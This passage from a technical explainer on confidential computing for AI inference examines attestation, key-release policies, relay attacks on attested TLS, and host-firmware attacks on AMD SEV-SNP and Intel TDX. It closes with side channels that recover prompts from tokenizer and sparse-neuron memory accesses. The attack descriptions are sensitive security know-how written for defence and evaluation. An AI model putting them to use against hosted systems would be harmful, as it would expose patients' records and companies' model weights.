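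Many services use two keys in the last step. One encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the first. The VM sends the encrypted weights key with its report, and the key service decrypts that key. This arrangement lets the company replace the second key without re-encrypting 140 GB of weights.

The confidential VM often verifies the GPU. The key service then doesn't receive the GPU's report and relies on the VM's code to have checked it properly, which is reasonable only if M covers that code. ENCLAVEX sends both the VM's report and the GPU's report to the key service.

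### What each check keeps out

If an administrator adds a remote login to the image, M changes and the key service doesn't send the keys. Debug mode needs a separate check because turning it on lets the host read the VM's memory but may leave M unchanged. The certificate chain rules out software that imitates a TEE. The GPU's report shows whether isolation is switched off or the firmware has been altered. Gu and colleagues assume a hostile host can install altered firmware.

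*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, is the best public evidence of what happens when a check is missing. Trail of Bits audited the service Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI, which runs on AMD's confidential VMs and NVIDIA's GPUs. It found 28 issues before launch, eight of them high-severity.

One flaw let outdated firmware pass as current. WhatsApp's client checked the patch level using a number that the firmware itself had written into the attestation report, so an attacker who had compromised an old version could report a newer one. Meta now reads the patch level from a certificate that AMD signs for the chip.

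The reports also lacked a nonce, so someone who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys and used them to run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the client's side of the connection in every report.

The measurement also had gaps. The VM loaded configuration files after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used a setting in them to load malicious code while the report stayed valid. The hypervisor also supplied unmeasured tables describing the VM's hardware, and could have listed fake devices in them to gain access to memory that isolation should protect. Meta restricted the settings and made the VM's bootloader verify the tables.

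Trail of Bits concludes that these flaws were in the implementation rather than the TEE model. That seems right, but it offers the hospital limited reassurance because the hospital depends on the implementation. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

### The hospital's own check

The key release protects the software company's weights but does little to protect the patient records. The company could approve an image that writes every record to a log, and its key service would release K to that image as designed. So the hospital's client has to check the server's attestation itself before it sends any records.

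When a doctor asks for a summary, the client sends a fresh nonce and receives a report from the VM. The client checks the certificates, compares M with the hospital's own list and only then encrypts the 16 KB record to the public key in the report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an alternative in which the client encrypts through a key service that lets only the approved TEE decrypt. In both designs the load balancer handles only ciphertext. If the provider instead decrypts the request at the edge of its network and then passes it to the TEE, the hospital has already shared the record with the provider.

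Each time the software company installs an update, M changes, and the client sends no records until someone at the hospital approves the new value. To approve it responsibly, the hospital must examine the source code and confirm that it produces the measured image, or rely on someone who has.

### What a valid report leaves out

A measurement identifies code but does not show what the code does. An image that leaks prompts still has a valid hash, so determining whether measured code is trustworthy is a separate problem.

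A boot measurement also doesn't record what happens after boot. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a running confidential VM and act there with full rights, without changing M. In their design, a module in the VM's kernel hashes the AI program itself, and the key service gives secrets only to that program. The kernel also disables memory dumps. The design added no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential VM, but it relies on the kernel withstanding someone who already has full rights inside the VM. Some of the designers work for Scontain, which makes the software that ENCLAVEX builds on.

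M also does not show who supplied a program's secrets. GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) describes a flaw in Contrast, Edgeless Systems' product for running workloads in confidential VMs. An attacker could set up Contrast's coordinator with a secret seed of their choosing, and it would still pass validation. Anyone who could redirect network traffic to this coordinator could then impersonate the real one.

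The report also doesn't show where the machine is. Certificates show that AMD or Intel made the chip, but an attacker who buys a server and runs the approved image at home gets an equally genuine report. Physical access makes other attacks possible, including theft of the attestation keys, so the hospital has good reason to care whose building the server is in. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation a machine belongs to. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs, which serves a similar purpose.

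All of this assumes that the signature is trustworthy. Some firmware flaws let an attacker forge reports, which is one reason to require a minimum firmware version.

### Who can edit the release policy

With key release, the right to decrypt depends on a policy rather than on holding the key. For the hospital's model, the policy might be "decrypt for a TEE with measurement M and debugging off". An administrator who can edit the policy, or an intruder with a stolen account as in the earlier Amazon example, could add "and for my account" and decrypt the weights on any computer without attacking the hardware.

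The legitimate VM keeps working and passing attestation, so only someone watching the policy log would notice. A more careful thief could add to the policy the measurement of an image that copies the weights out, which would look much like a routine software release.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, under the model owner's account. It may already support attestation rules, but anyone who takes over the account or the provider can change them.

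The second place is a machine that the model owner controls, perhaps with another provider or on its own premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. It does stop someone who has taken over the cloud account, but the owner's machine also has administrators, and one of them could change the rules. The model owner also has to build a secure key store, protect a connection over an outside network and write code that validates attestation reports correctly. The WhatsApp audit suggests that validating the reports is harder than it looks.

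The third place is inside the TEE, where the service generates the key and never lets it leave, so no administrator has an outside copy to release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND, a research institute, effectively requires this for its two highest levels of weight security, which are meant to resist state-backed thieves. But some confidential VMs have no persistent secret storage, so the key may exist only in encrypted memory and disappear when the operator stops the VM.

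ENCLAVEX takes an intermediate approach by running a key service in a separate TEE, which users attest before they submit their policy. This protects the service from its host but leaves open who may submit a new policy later.

For the first two places, the software company can require two people to approve each policy change, and it should log every decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to decrypt the weights. That could suit the hospital's model, which needs K only when a VM starts, but someone would have to connect the key service whenever a server restarts, including overnight.

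### Old images that still pass

Suppose release 12 of the software company's image has a bug that lets an outsider read other people's prompts. The company fixes it in release 13 and adds the new measurement to the policy, but leaves the old one there in case engineers need to roll back. An administrator at the cloud provider can still start release 12. The hardware is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is in the policy, so the key service sends K, and the administrator can then use the bug to read prompts.

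The company should revoke the old measurement by deleting it from every approved list, in the key service and in the clients. Before doing so, it should replace the VMs that still run release 12, because any that restart after the deletion will not get a key.

Revocation protects the hospital better than it protects the company. Once the hospital's client drops release 12 from its list, it sends no more records to VMs running that release. But a VM already running release 12 has the weights in memory, and changing K doesn't remove them. The host controls how long that VM keeps running.

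The same requirement applies to firmware. Meta hard-codes the minimum firmware patch levels that WhatsApp's client enforces, so an old copy of the app presumably applies an old minimum.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

The hospital's client has to confirm that the TEE in the report is also the machine at the other end of its encrypted connection. Protocols that check the report and the connection together are called attested TLS. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced a method called RA-TLS for an earlier Intel technology, warned that a compromised machine could pass off another system's properties as its own. GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023) described a weakness in Constellation, software for confidential clusters. A privileged insider at the cloud provider could add their own machine to a customer's cluster because Constellation had not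 tied the connection's public key to the measured state.

Recent research distinguishes diversion attacks from relay attacks. In a diversion attack, the client reaches a different server from the one it wanted. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, explain that RA-TLS and a draft internet standard send attestation evidence instead of the certificate that normally identifies a server. The client therefore learns that approved software is running on genuine hardware, but not whose server it is. In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker, who presents a genuine TEE's report as their own.

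The relay research concerns intra-handshake attestation, in which the server produces its report during connection setup. Suppose the report contains only the client's nonce. An attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine TEE, get back a valid report and hand it to the client. The report isn't tied to the attacker's encryption keys, so the client accepts it and sends the patient record to the attacker. Including the server's public key in the report blocks this simple attack because the attacker can't sign as the server. This protection fails if the matching private key leaks.

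Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, states the missing property as a formula. For all evidence ev and connection secrets x and y:

Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

When a client accepts a report, its connection must have the same secret as the connection on which the server issued that report. In a relay, the two secrets differ. Sardar defines three levels of this requirement, depending on which secret has to match. The first is the initial shared secret, the second is the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the third is the key that encrypts the client's data, such as the patient record.

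The researchers tested the candidate methods with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The table follows *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September draft (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). The information on Meta's original method comes instead from Sardar's April talk.

| Value that ties the report to the connection | Systems that used it |
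|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's WhatsApp service, originally |
| Client's separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's opening message) | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast; Cocos AI 0.8.2; a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype; Meta's updated specification |
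| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 06 of the draft internet standard |

All seven failed, and none includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. Meta introduced its original method to fix the replay flaw that Trail of Bits had found. The method stopped old reports from working indefinitely but did not tie new ones to the right connection. Trail of Bits had recommended a stronger method based on the record of the whole handshake. In a March message to the internet's standards body, the IETF, Sardar (2026) noted that the audit had not used formal methods.

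### How serious the flaw is, and what vendors did

*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers one product, Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in confidential VMs. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a processor flaw that leaks data during speculative execution. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

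This precondition matters because someone who can extract a key from a TEE may well be able to extract prompts too. The protocol flaw also lets the attacker use the stolen key to impersonate the TEE from another machine. The key-release steps above have a similar weakness, since anyone who obtains sk can decrypt K.

The September draft argues that the key could also leak through poor random numbers. It cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but acknowledges that this doesn't show that any particular attested-TLS product is broken. The draft also calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, and compares the severity score of CVE-2026-33697, 7.5 out of 10, with 5.3 for BadRAM, a known attack on AMD's memory protection. I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because the scores don't measure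 how likely an attack is, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw as a local attack of high complexity.

 

Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke only one way of building the protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself remain sound. The formal results support that reading.

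Cocos AI acknowledged the relay attacks in *TLS and TEEs* in February 2026. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by its engineers Oina and Miladinovic, later announced a redesign that reaches the second level, and CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists only versions before 0.9.0 as affected. Customers who upgrade should also revoke the measurements of their old images, or a host could start a vulnerable version again. In August Cocos AI published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. One concerned a verifier that accepted AMD reports even when the field that ties them to the connection was empty.

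According to the September draft, the consortium archived its prototype in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast the same month. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. The draft still lists Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. That assessment comes from the people who found the vulnerability, and an Internet-Draft is a working document that can be published without the IETF's approval.

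The affected draft standard was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and his co-authors object that the first round still lacks a shared secret and that the second makes it unnecessary. Sardar has a stake in this dispute because he also co-authored a competing proposal for attestation after the handshake.

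In that approach, the client and server first complete an ordinary TLS connection. The client then sends a fresh request over it, and the server returns its report in a message tied to that connection. Sardar (2026) outlined this exchange in March to the Crypto Forum Research Group of the Internet Research Task Force. Sardar's April talk lists no known attacks on this method. Sardar also explains there that attestation during the handshake can reach the second level at most, because the report can't contain a value derived from the key that encrypts the client's data. That key depends on the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the report.

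Other researchers are trying to fix the problem without changing TLS. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which its developers tested on confidential VMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. *TEE Anchor* would make the client also check who owns the machine. It argues that, under its assumptions, the private key can leak only through a physical attack, so a server in a trusted organisation's building is also safe from relay attacks.

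Attestation after the handshake requires an extra exchange of messages. In an earlier talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Sardar himself cited this delay as a drawback and favoured attestation during the handshake. The delay hardly matters for the hospital, because one more exchange with a data centre in the same country might take a few tens of milliseconds, and a doctor already waits longer than that for the first word of a summary.

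## Host software that switches the protection off

The hospital can rely on attestation only if the processor has set up its own protection correctly, and that setup depends on the operator's software. When a server starts, it runs firmware from the motherboard's maker, and the hypervisor later turns on the processor's isolation. The operator can replace both without opening the server. AMD and Intel accept this and still promise that confidential VMs stay secret and unaltered. A successful attack through the firmware or hypervisor therefore breaks that promise, unlike the physical attacks they exclude.

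Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least six such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. Google found a comparable flaw in Intel TDX.

### How Fabricked leaves the access table blank

*Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs two separate faults in AMD's design. All three researchers work at ETH Zurich, where most of the attacks in this section were developed.

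AMD builds its server processors from several small chips connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which sends each memory request either to main memory or to a device such as a network card. Different motherboards have different devices, so AMD lets the board's boot firmware (UEFI or BIOS) set the device routes at every start, even though it treats that firmware as untrusted. A small security processor on the chip, which runs only AMD's firmware, apparently sets the routes to main memory, and the researchers could not change those.

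When the hypervisor switches SEV-SNP on, the security processor also fills in the Reverse Map Table, AMD's record of the owner of each memory page. Fabricked stops these initial entries from reaching memory.

The first fault is that AMD's security processor did not check whether the device routes were locked. Once the boot firmware has finished with the routes, it should send the processor a request to lock them. Malicious firmware can leave that request out, and the hypervisor could then change the routes later.

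The second fault is in how the fabric routes the security processor's requests for main memory. It checks the device routes first and follows any that match, whereas it uses the memory routes for requests from an ordinary processor core. A false device route covering the table's addresses therefore sends the security processor's writes to a place where no device responds, and the fabric discards them. The researchers could not tell whether this routing order is a hardware bug or intended behaviour.

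The security processor then reports that SEV-SNP started successfully, although the table still contains whatever the hypervisor had already written there. The table also controls access to its own memory, so the hypervisor can leave itself permission to keep editing the table.

AMD had anticipated part of this. Its firmware maps the system's memory and checks that the table doesn't overlap any device region. But the routes can still change after the map is made, so the check can pass using an outdated map.

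### Debugging a production VM and forging its report

The researchers tested two consequences on an EPYC 9135, an AMD Zen 5 server processor. Both involve a page of memory where the security processor stores a VM's details, including its measurement and whether the host may debug it. The security processor encrypts that page, but only the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it.

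In the first test, the host turned debugging on after attestation had shown it to be off. The host can't read the encrypted setting or choose its new value, but each random change has a one-in-two chance of turning debugging on, so the expected number of tries is two. In 1,006 experiments, it took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds, and never more than 21 tries. Once debugging is on, the security processor decrypts and changes the VM's memory on the hypervisor's command.

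The VM detects neither the failed attempts nor the successful one. In the hospital's case, the client would check an accurate report and send the patient record. The host could then read the record or delete the penicillin allergy from it. The host could also read K, the key to the weights file.

In the second test, the researchers forged attestation by replacing a malicious VM's measurement with that of a harmless image. The security processor then signed a report describing the harmless image. This worked every time. A key service that received such a report would send K to the attacker's software.

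Only an administrator who controls the boot firmware as well as the hypervisor could carry out this attack. Many motherboards accept only firmware that their maker has signed, and cloud providers stop customers who rent whole servers from replacing it. Schlüter and colleagues used an ASRock board that accepts modified firmware. However, large providers often design their own boards, so the signing requirement wouldn't stop a provider acting as a company or under orders from a government. If the hospital ran the model in its own server room, its IT department could buy the kind of board the researchers used. The software company's weights would then be more exposed than in a large cloud, where one rogue engineer probably can't replace boot firmware unnoticed.

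### AMD's fix, and why it does not stop Mior

AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), lists it as CVE-2025-54510 and attributes it to the missing check on the lock. AMD released corrected firmware for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The bulletin's description mentions only some Zen 5 products, but AMD also lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. The researchers had no suitable board for testing those two generations.

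AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score includes a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers read a protected VM's memory. An operator who installs patches in order of severity score would probably install this one too late.

Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the security processor check the lock and then redraw its memory map. They also proposed that the fabric send the security processor's memory requests by the memory routes, a change that might require a new generation of processors.

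Mior, another attack from ETH Zurich, also exploits the routing. It sends the security processor's writes and reads to a device the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked discards the writes, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page on the researchers' project site. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers believe the security processor reads its entries back to check them. In their test, a graphics card stored the entries and returned them, so the check passed while part of the real table stayed blank.

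The consequences are the same as with Fabricked. On one EPYC 9135, the team enabled debugging on a VM and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts. It also made a malicious VM's report describe a harmless image. AMD's optional feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor did not prevent this, because the security processor does the decrypting. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but could not test them.

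AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior. The Hacker News reports that the researchers call Mior a separate flaw, unrelated to the fix, and that it also worked on firmware from before the fix. Mior requires an extra device, but a server that runs AI models already contains graphics cards, so the operator probably wouldn't have to open the server to add one.

AMD dates its security firmware for Mior to 12 August 2026. When the attack became public in November, AMD did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware for their BIOS updates until December.

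### Three more broken assumptions

RMPocalypse came first, in October 2025. The Reverse Map Table protects itself, but only once it exists, which Schlüter and colleagues call a catch-22. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a server maker's summary of AMD's bulletin, describes the flaw as insufficient access control that lets an administrator write to the table during initialisation.

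The security processor is allowed to change certain control settings on the chip that the hypervisor is not. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how false routing redirects the security processor's routine memory accesses to those settings. The researchers used this to remove the barrier that keeps devices out of a confidential VM's memory. AMD assigned the numbers CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972.

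Staleus exploits caches, the small stores of recently used data inside a processor, rather than the routing. A core's cache may hold a newer value than main memory, and the hardware normally ensures that every component gets the newer one. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) explains that the hypervisor could switch this coordination off for the security processor. The security processor then read outdated values, and a core's cache could later overwrite data the security processor had written. AMD lists this flaw as CVE-2025-54509.

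| Attack | Assumption it breaks | What the attacker must control | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Nobody else can write to the table while the processor creates it | Administrator rights on the host | AMD lists Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| Fabricked | The security processor's writes reach main memory | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Tested on Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | The security processor changes control settings only on purpose | Hypervisor | Tested on Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
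| Staleus | The security processor and the cores see the same data | Hypervisor | Tested on Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | What the security processor reads back comes from main memory | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | Tested on Zen 5 |

BreakFAST and Staleus are arguably more worrying than Fabricked. The researchers report a 100% success rate for both, and neither requires modified boot firmware. On an unpatched server, malware that has taken over the hypervisor would be enough to carry out either attack, so the hospital would have to fear an outside criminal as well as a dishonest provider.

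The sixth attack, StackWarp, interferes with a core's stack engine rather than with the security processor. The stack engine tracks where a program stores its temporary data. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP can't guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core, is on. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that the attack can recover a private RSA key from a single faulty signature and give an attacker full rights inside the VM. AMD had released microcode updates for it in July and October 2025.

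### Google's review of Intel's live migration

Intel has no separate security processor of this kind. The TDX module runs on the ordinary cores in a reserved area of memory, so XCA rules out Staleus on Intel hardware. It is less clear whether false routing could work there. Intel's processors verify the boot firmware's settings with a routine called MCHECK, but Intel doesn't publish the routine's code or documentation, and Schlüter and colleagues gave up on testing it. They cite an earlier review in which Google found no weakness against malicious boot firmware but complained about the missing documentation and code.

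The ETH Zurich team chose AMD partly because AMD had published enough source code to study, so the larger number of published attacks on AMD is weak evidence that Intel is safer.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint review by Google and Intel. Live migration moves a running VM to another server so that an operator can repair or update the first one without interrupting the service. An ordinary hypervisor copies the VM's memory across, but with TDX the hypervisor must not read that memory, so the process has more steps.

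1. A small service VM on each server checks the other machine's security versions against a migration policy, and the two exchange encryption keys.
2. The TDX module on the first server encrypts the VM's memory and settings in bundles while the VM keeps running.
3. The hypervisor carries the bundles to the second server, where another TDX module verifies and decrypts them.
4. The first module pauses the VM, and the hypervisor transfers the processor state and any memory that has changed since.
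5. The VM resumes on the second server. Some of its memory may arrive later.

Two new features, migration and the ability to run smaller VMs inside a confidential VM, added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module. They also created a second way to build a confidential VM, by importing its state from elsewhere. The import can stop partway and return control to the hypervisor, so the module has to make sure nothing has changed in the meantime.

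The reviewers focused on the functions that the hypervisor or a VM can call. They wrote a toolkit to test those functions on a real TDX server and used Google's Gemini model to help with the analysis. Automated code-checking tools found little. The review found five vulnerabilities. One let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM, and the other four let a hostile hypervisor or VM read the TDX module's confidential memory.

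Except where the reviewers noted otherwise, these flaws were in the newest production release as of mid-2025, so a customer who insisted on current firmware would still have been exposed. Intel told Google that it had fixed all five in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform.

The review did not cover the service VM from step 1, which wasn't ready, or MCHECK, whose code Intel did not make available, though migration depends on both. The reviewers also excluded side channels that reveal memory access patterns. If the hospital's model doesn't need to move between servers, the software company can reasonably ask the provider for a VM that can't migrate, although the migration code would still be in the TDX module.

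### Why an isolated GPU does not help

NVIDIA's GPU isolation requires a confidential VM on the main processor. That VM has the privileges to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising it undermines the GPU's protection too. Their test server paired H100 GPUs with AMD Zen 4 processors, the generation on which BreakFAST and Staleus work.

An attacker who can read the hospital's VM doesn't need a flaw in the GPU, because the VM's memory contains both K and the session keys for the GPU's traffic.

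There is much less evidence that host software can defeat the GPU's own protection. A security processor on the H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on the main control firmware before starting it, and the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found exposed no weights or prompts. But NVIDIA keeps that firmware closed, so outsiders have been able to examine AMD's firmware much more closely.

### How a customer learns that the patch is there

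Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the new firmware. The firmware version in the attestation report is better evidence than the provider's word.

The Fabricked and Mior demonstrations forged the VM's measurement, which sits in memory that the hypervisor should not be able to change. A verifier can still check the firmware version when a report is forged this way by taking the patch level from AMD's certificate for the chip, as Meta's corrected WhatsApp client does. Old firmware therefore can't easily pass as new, even if attackers can make it misreport which image a VM contains.

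The version has to be a condition for releasing keys because nothing else in the report may reveal the danger. On a server that is vulnerable to Fabricked, the hospital's VM can start from the approved image with debugging off, and the host turns debugging on afterwards. The software company's policy should therefore be:

release K only if M is approved, debugging is off, and v ≥ v_min(p)

Here v is the firmware's security version and v_min(p) is the lowest acceptable version for processor series p. The minimum has to depend on the series because AMD numbers each series' firmware separately. For Fabricked, AMD gives a minimum of 5 for Zen 5 servers and 28 for Zen 4 servers. A policy that applied a minimum of 5 to both would accept a Zen 4 server at version 27, which lacks the fix.

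For Zen 3, AMD requires version 29 and a particular value in a separate field, the mitigation bit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin on a flaw that requires physical access, uses a third field, the platform info bit, to mark its fix. Verification code that compares only version numbers would miss both bits.

Each component that Intel's TDX relies on has a security version number, which appears in the attestation report. After a serious flaw, Intel can perform a TCB recovery, which makes attestation show older versions as less secure. Swidowski and colleagues stress that customers may have an outside service check the attestation but remain responsible for deciding whether the result is good enough.

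A version number also describes only the machine that produced the report. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) examined a mathematical model of AMD's design and found that a cloud provider could convince a third party that a VM was running on up-to-date firmware when it wasn't. The analysis proposes small design changes that would let outsiders detect a VM's move to a vulnerable server. If the platform allows migration, the hospital's client should ask for a new report with each session, although this alone may not reveal every such move.

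Raising the minimum can also stop the service. AMD delivers platform firmware to server makers, who build it into BIOS updates that the operator must then install. If the software company raises v_min as soon as AMD publishes a bulletin, any VM that restarts on a server still waiting for its update gets no key, and the doctors get no summaries. The company could agree a deadline with the provider in advance, but a longer deadline gives the host more time to use a published attack.

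### The months before anyone outside knows

The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first fix 115 days later and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026, 254 days after the report. For BreakFAST, 228 days passed between the private report and the agreed publication date of 12 May 2026.

This delay is normal for security flaws, since makers need time to write patches and operators need time to install them. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that it is awkward in confidential computing, because cloud providers have to learn about a flaw before their customers do in order to install the patch, but are also the potential attackers. The team reported Fabricked only to AMD and left AMD to coordinate with everyone else.

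The hospital and the software company could have shortened their exposure to Fabricked, without knowing about it, by requiring the newest available firmware. That policy would have excluded unpatched Zen 5 servers starting in late November 2025, more than four months before the bulletin describing the flaw came out. Such a rule gives no protection before a patch exists, or against a flaw that an attacker has found and kept secret.

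A patch also can't undo a theft, and the software company would probably never learn that a host had read K, because the VM can't see the change to its debug setting. Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited the TDX flaws against Google's customers. This somewhat reassures customers about outside attackers, but one worried about Google itself has to rely on Google's own account.

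## What an operator can infer without reading memory

Suppose the cloud provider has installed every patch, so the host can't read or alter the hospital's confidential VM or forge its attestation report. The host can still observe the VM's activity, because it assigns the VM's physical memory, shares the processor's caches with it and carries its network traffic. Each of these can become a side channel.

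Chip makers mostly leave this problem to their customers. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes leaks through shared processor hardware, and AMD explicitly excludes a hypervisor that monitors which pages a VM accesses (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, *TDXRay*, 2026). Customers therefore can't count on a patch for these leaks.

### How locations reveal words

A language model works with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into fragments and looks up each fragment's number in a table.

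| Fragment | Position in the table |
|---|---|
| no | 3 |
| pen | 7 |
| icillin | 2 |
| allergy | 5 |

For the text "no penicillin allergy", the VM reads positions 3, 7, 2 and 5. The host sees this sequence but none of the contents. Most models have a public vocabulary, and the table stays in place while the program runs, so the host can send its own prompts, note which position the VM reads for each fragment, and then translate anyone's prompt. If the sequence is only 7, 2, 5, the host can read it as "penicillin allergy" and knows that the patient is allergic.

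Encrypting the table makes no difference, because each fragment w has its own position, p = f(w). Anyone who has learnt f can work out w from p.

Real tokenizers take more steps, but those steps leak too. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with byte-pair encoding, the method in many current models, applied to the word "BPE" and the space before it. The tokenizer starts from the single characters "_", "B", "P" and "E", where "_" stands for the space. It looks up each neighbouring pair in a table of permitted merges, joins the pair with the highest priority and repeats. The host sees which pairs the tokenizer looks up but not which pair it joins. In the next round, the tokenizer looks up a pair that contains "_B", so it must have joined those two characters. By following the rounds to the end, the host recovers the fragments "_B" and "PE".

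### Reading a prompt from one trace

Researchers already knew that a host could watch a TDX machine's caches. *TDXploit* (2025) recovered an encryption key from a deliberately leaky cipher program after observing 8,986 encryptions. *TDXRay* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) recovered a prompt from a single observation.

The attacker in this study controls the hypervisor but has no physical access to the server and no accomplice inside the VM. TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block some of a VM's pages so that it can move memory or migrate the VM. If the VM tries to access a blocked page, it stops, and the attacker learns which page it tried to access. The attacker then records the page, unblocks it and lets the VM continue.

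This narrows each lookup to a 4-kilobyte page, which contains about 59 entries of the tokenizer's table for Llama 3.2. To find the right one, the host uses the processor's caches, which store data in 64-byte lines. The host can't read the VM's lines, but it can tell whether the VM has just used one, for example by timing its own access to the same physical address.

The host first has to find the table. In the test with Llama 3.2, the table's 128,256 entries lay on 2,175 pages, and locating them with specially chosen prompts took about six hours. The host needs to do this only once per run, since the table doesn't move until the program restarts.

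Hornetz and colleagues then had a confidential VM process 500 one-sentence questions, each of them once. They passed the recovered fragments to a commercial language model, which picked out the original prompt, and scored the result as follows:

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

Here P is the real prompt, P′ is the recovered one, |P| is the number of characters in P, and d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The average was 91.5% for Llama 3.2, with 287 of the 500 prompts recovered perfectly, and 94.2% for Gemma 3, with 316 recovered perfectly.

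Text recovered with a high similarity score can still contain a serious error. If the attacker recovers "no penicillin allergy" as "penicillin allergy", the similarity is 86% (18 of 21 characters), but the meaning is reversed.

In a second test, the researchers used 500 invented personal profiles, which are closer to patient records. They counted a success only when a detail appeared word for word in the raw output. They recovered the US Social Security number in 90.8% of cases with Llama and 99.8% with Gemma, and complete card details in 79.2% and 93.6%, respectively.

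The victim in these tests was easier to watch than the hospital's service would be. Its VM had a single virtual processor and no GPU, and it ran models with one billion parameters. On a large server that handles many requests at once, the host would have to separate lookups that overlap in time. The host also needs to send prompts during the setup, which is easy if the software company sells accounts to anyone and harder if the VM accepts requests only from the hospital.

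A GPU would probably not help. Hornetz and colleagues say on the project's website that isolating the GPU offers no protection, because tokenization happens on the main processor before the model starts. All three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable. They did not test AMD's processors, which have different interfaces, but earlier researchers had demonstrated page and cache monitoring on them.

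### When the model skips part of its weights

The tokenizer leaks because it reads different memory for different words. Most of a language model's arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because the program multiplies by the same weights whatever the text is. Some serving programs do vary the arithmetic with the text, to save time.

A model's neurons are small units that each have their own weights. In some models, most neurons output zero for any given token. The program can save work by skipping the weights those outputs would be multiplied by, since the result would be zero. The weights it reads therefore depend on the text.

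In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) exploited this in a TDX VM running PowerInfer, which skips weights in this way. A neuron's weights fill 6 to 8 kilobytes in the five models they tested, so the host can see whether the VM read them by blocking pages, without examining the caches. The host operates the disk, so it can find the right pages when the VM loads the model from it.

Each token then produces a pattern of neurons that are on or off. Fifteen neurons could in theory distinguish 2^15 = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the 32,000 in the smallest vocabulary tested. In practice, the researchers monitored up to 100 neurons in the first layer. They worked out the text afterwards with their own copy of the model. For each position, they used the copy to rank the most likely next tokens, then tried them in order until one produced the observed pattern.

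With 100 neurons, the recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences in which 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the service by 3.7 to 7.2%. A customer would struggle to notice that, since the ordinary slowdown from isolation varies by more.

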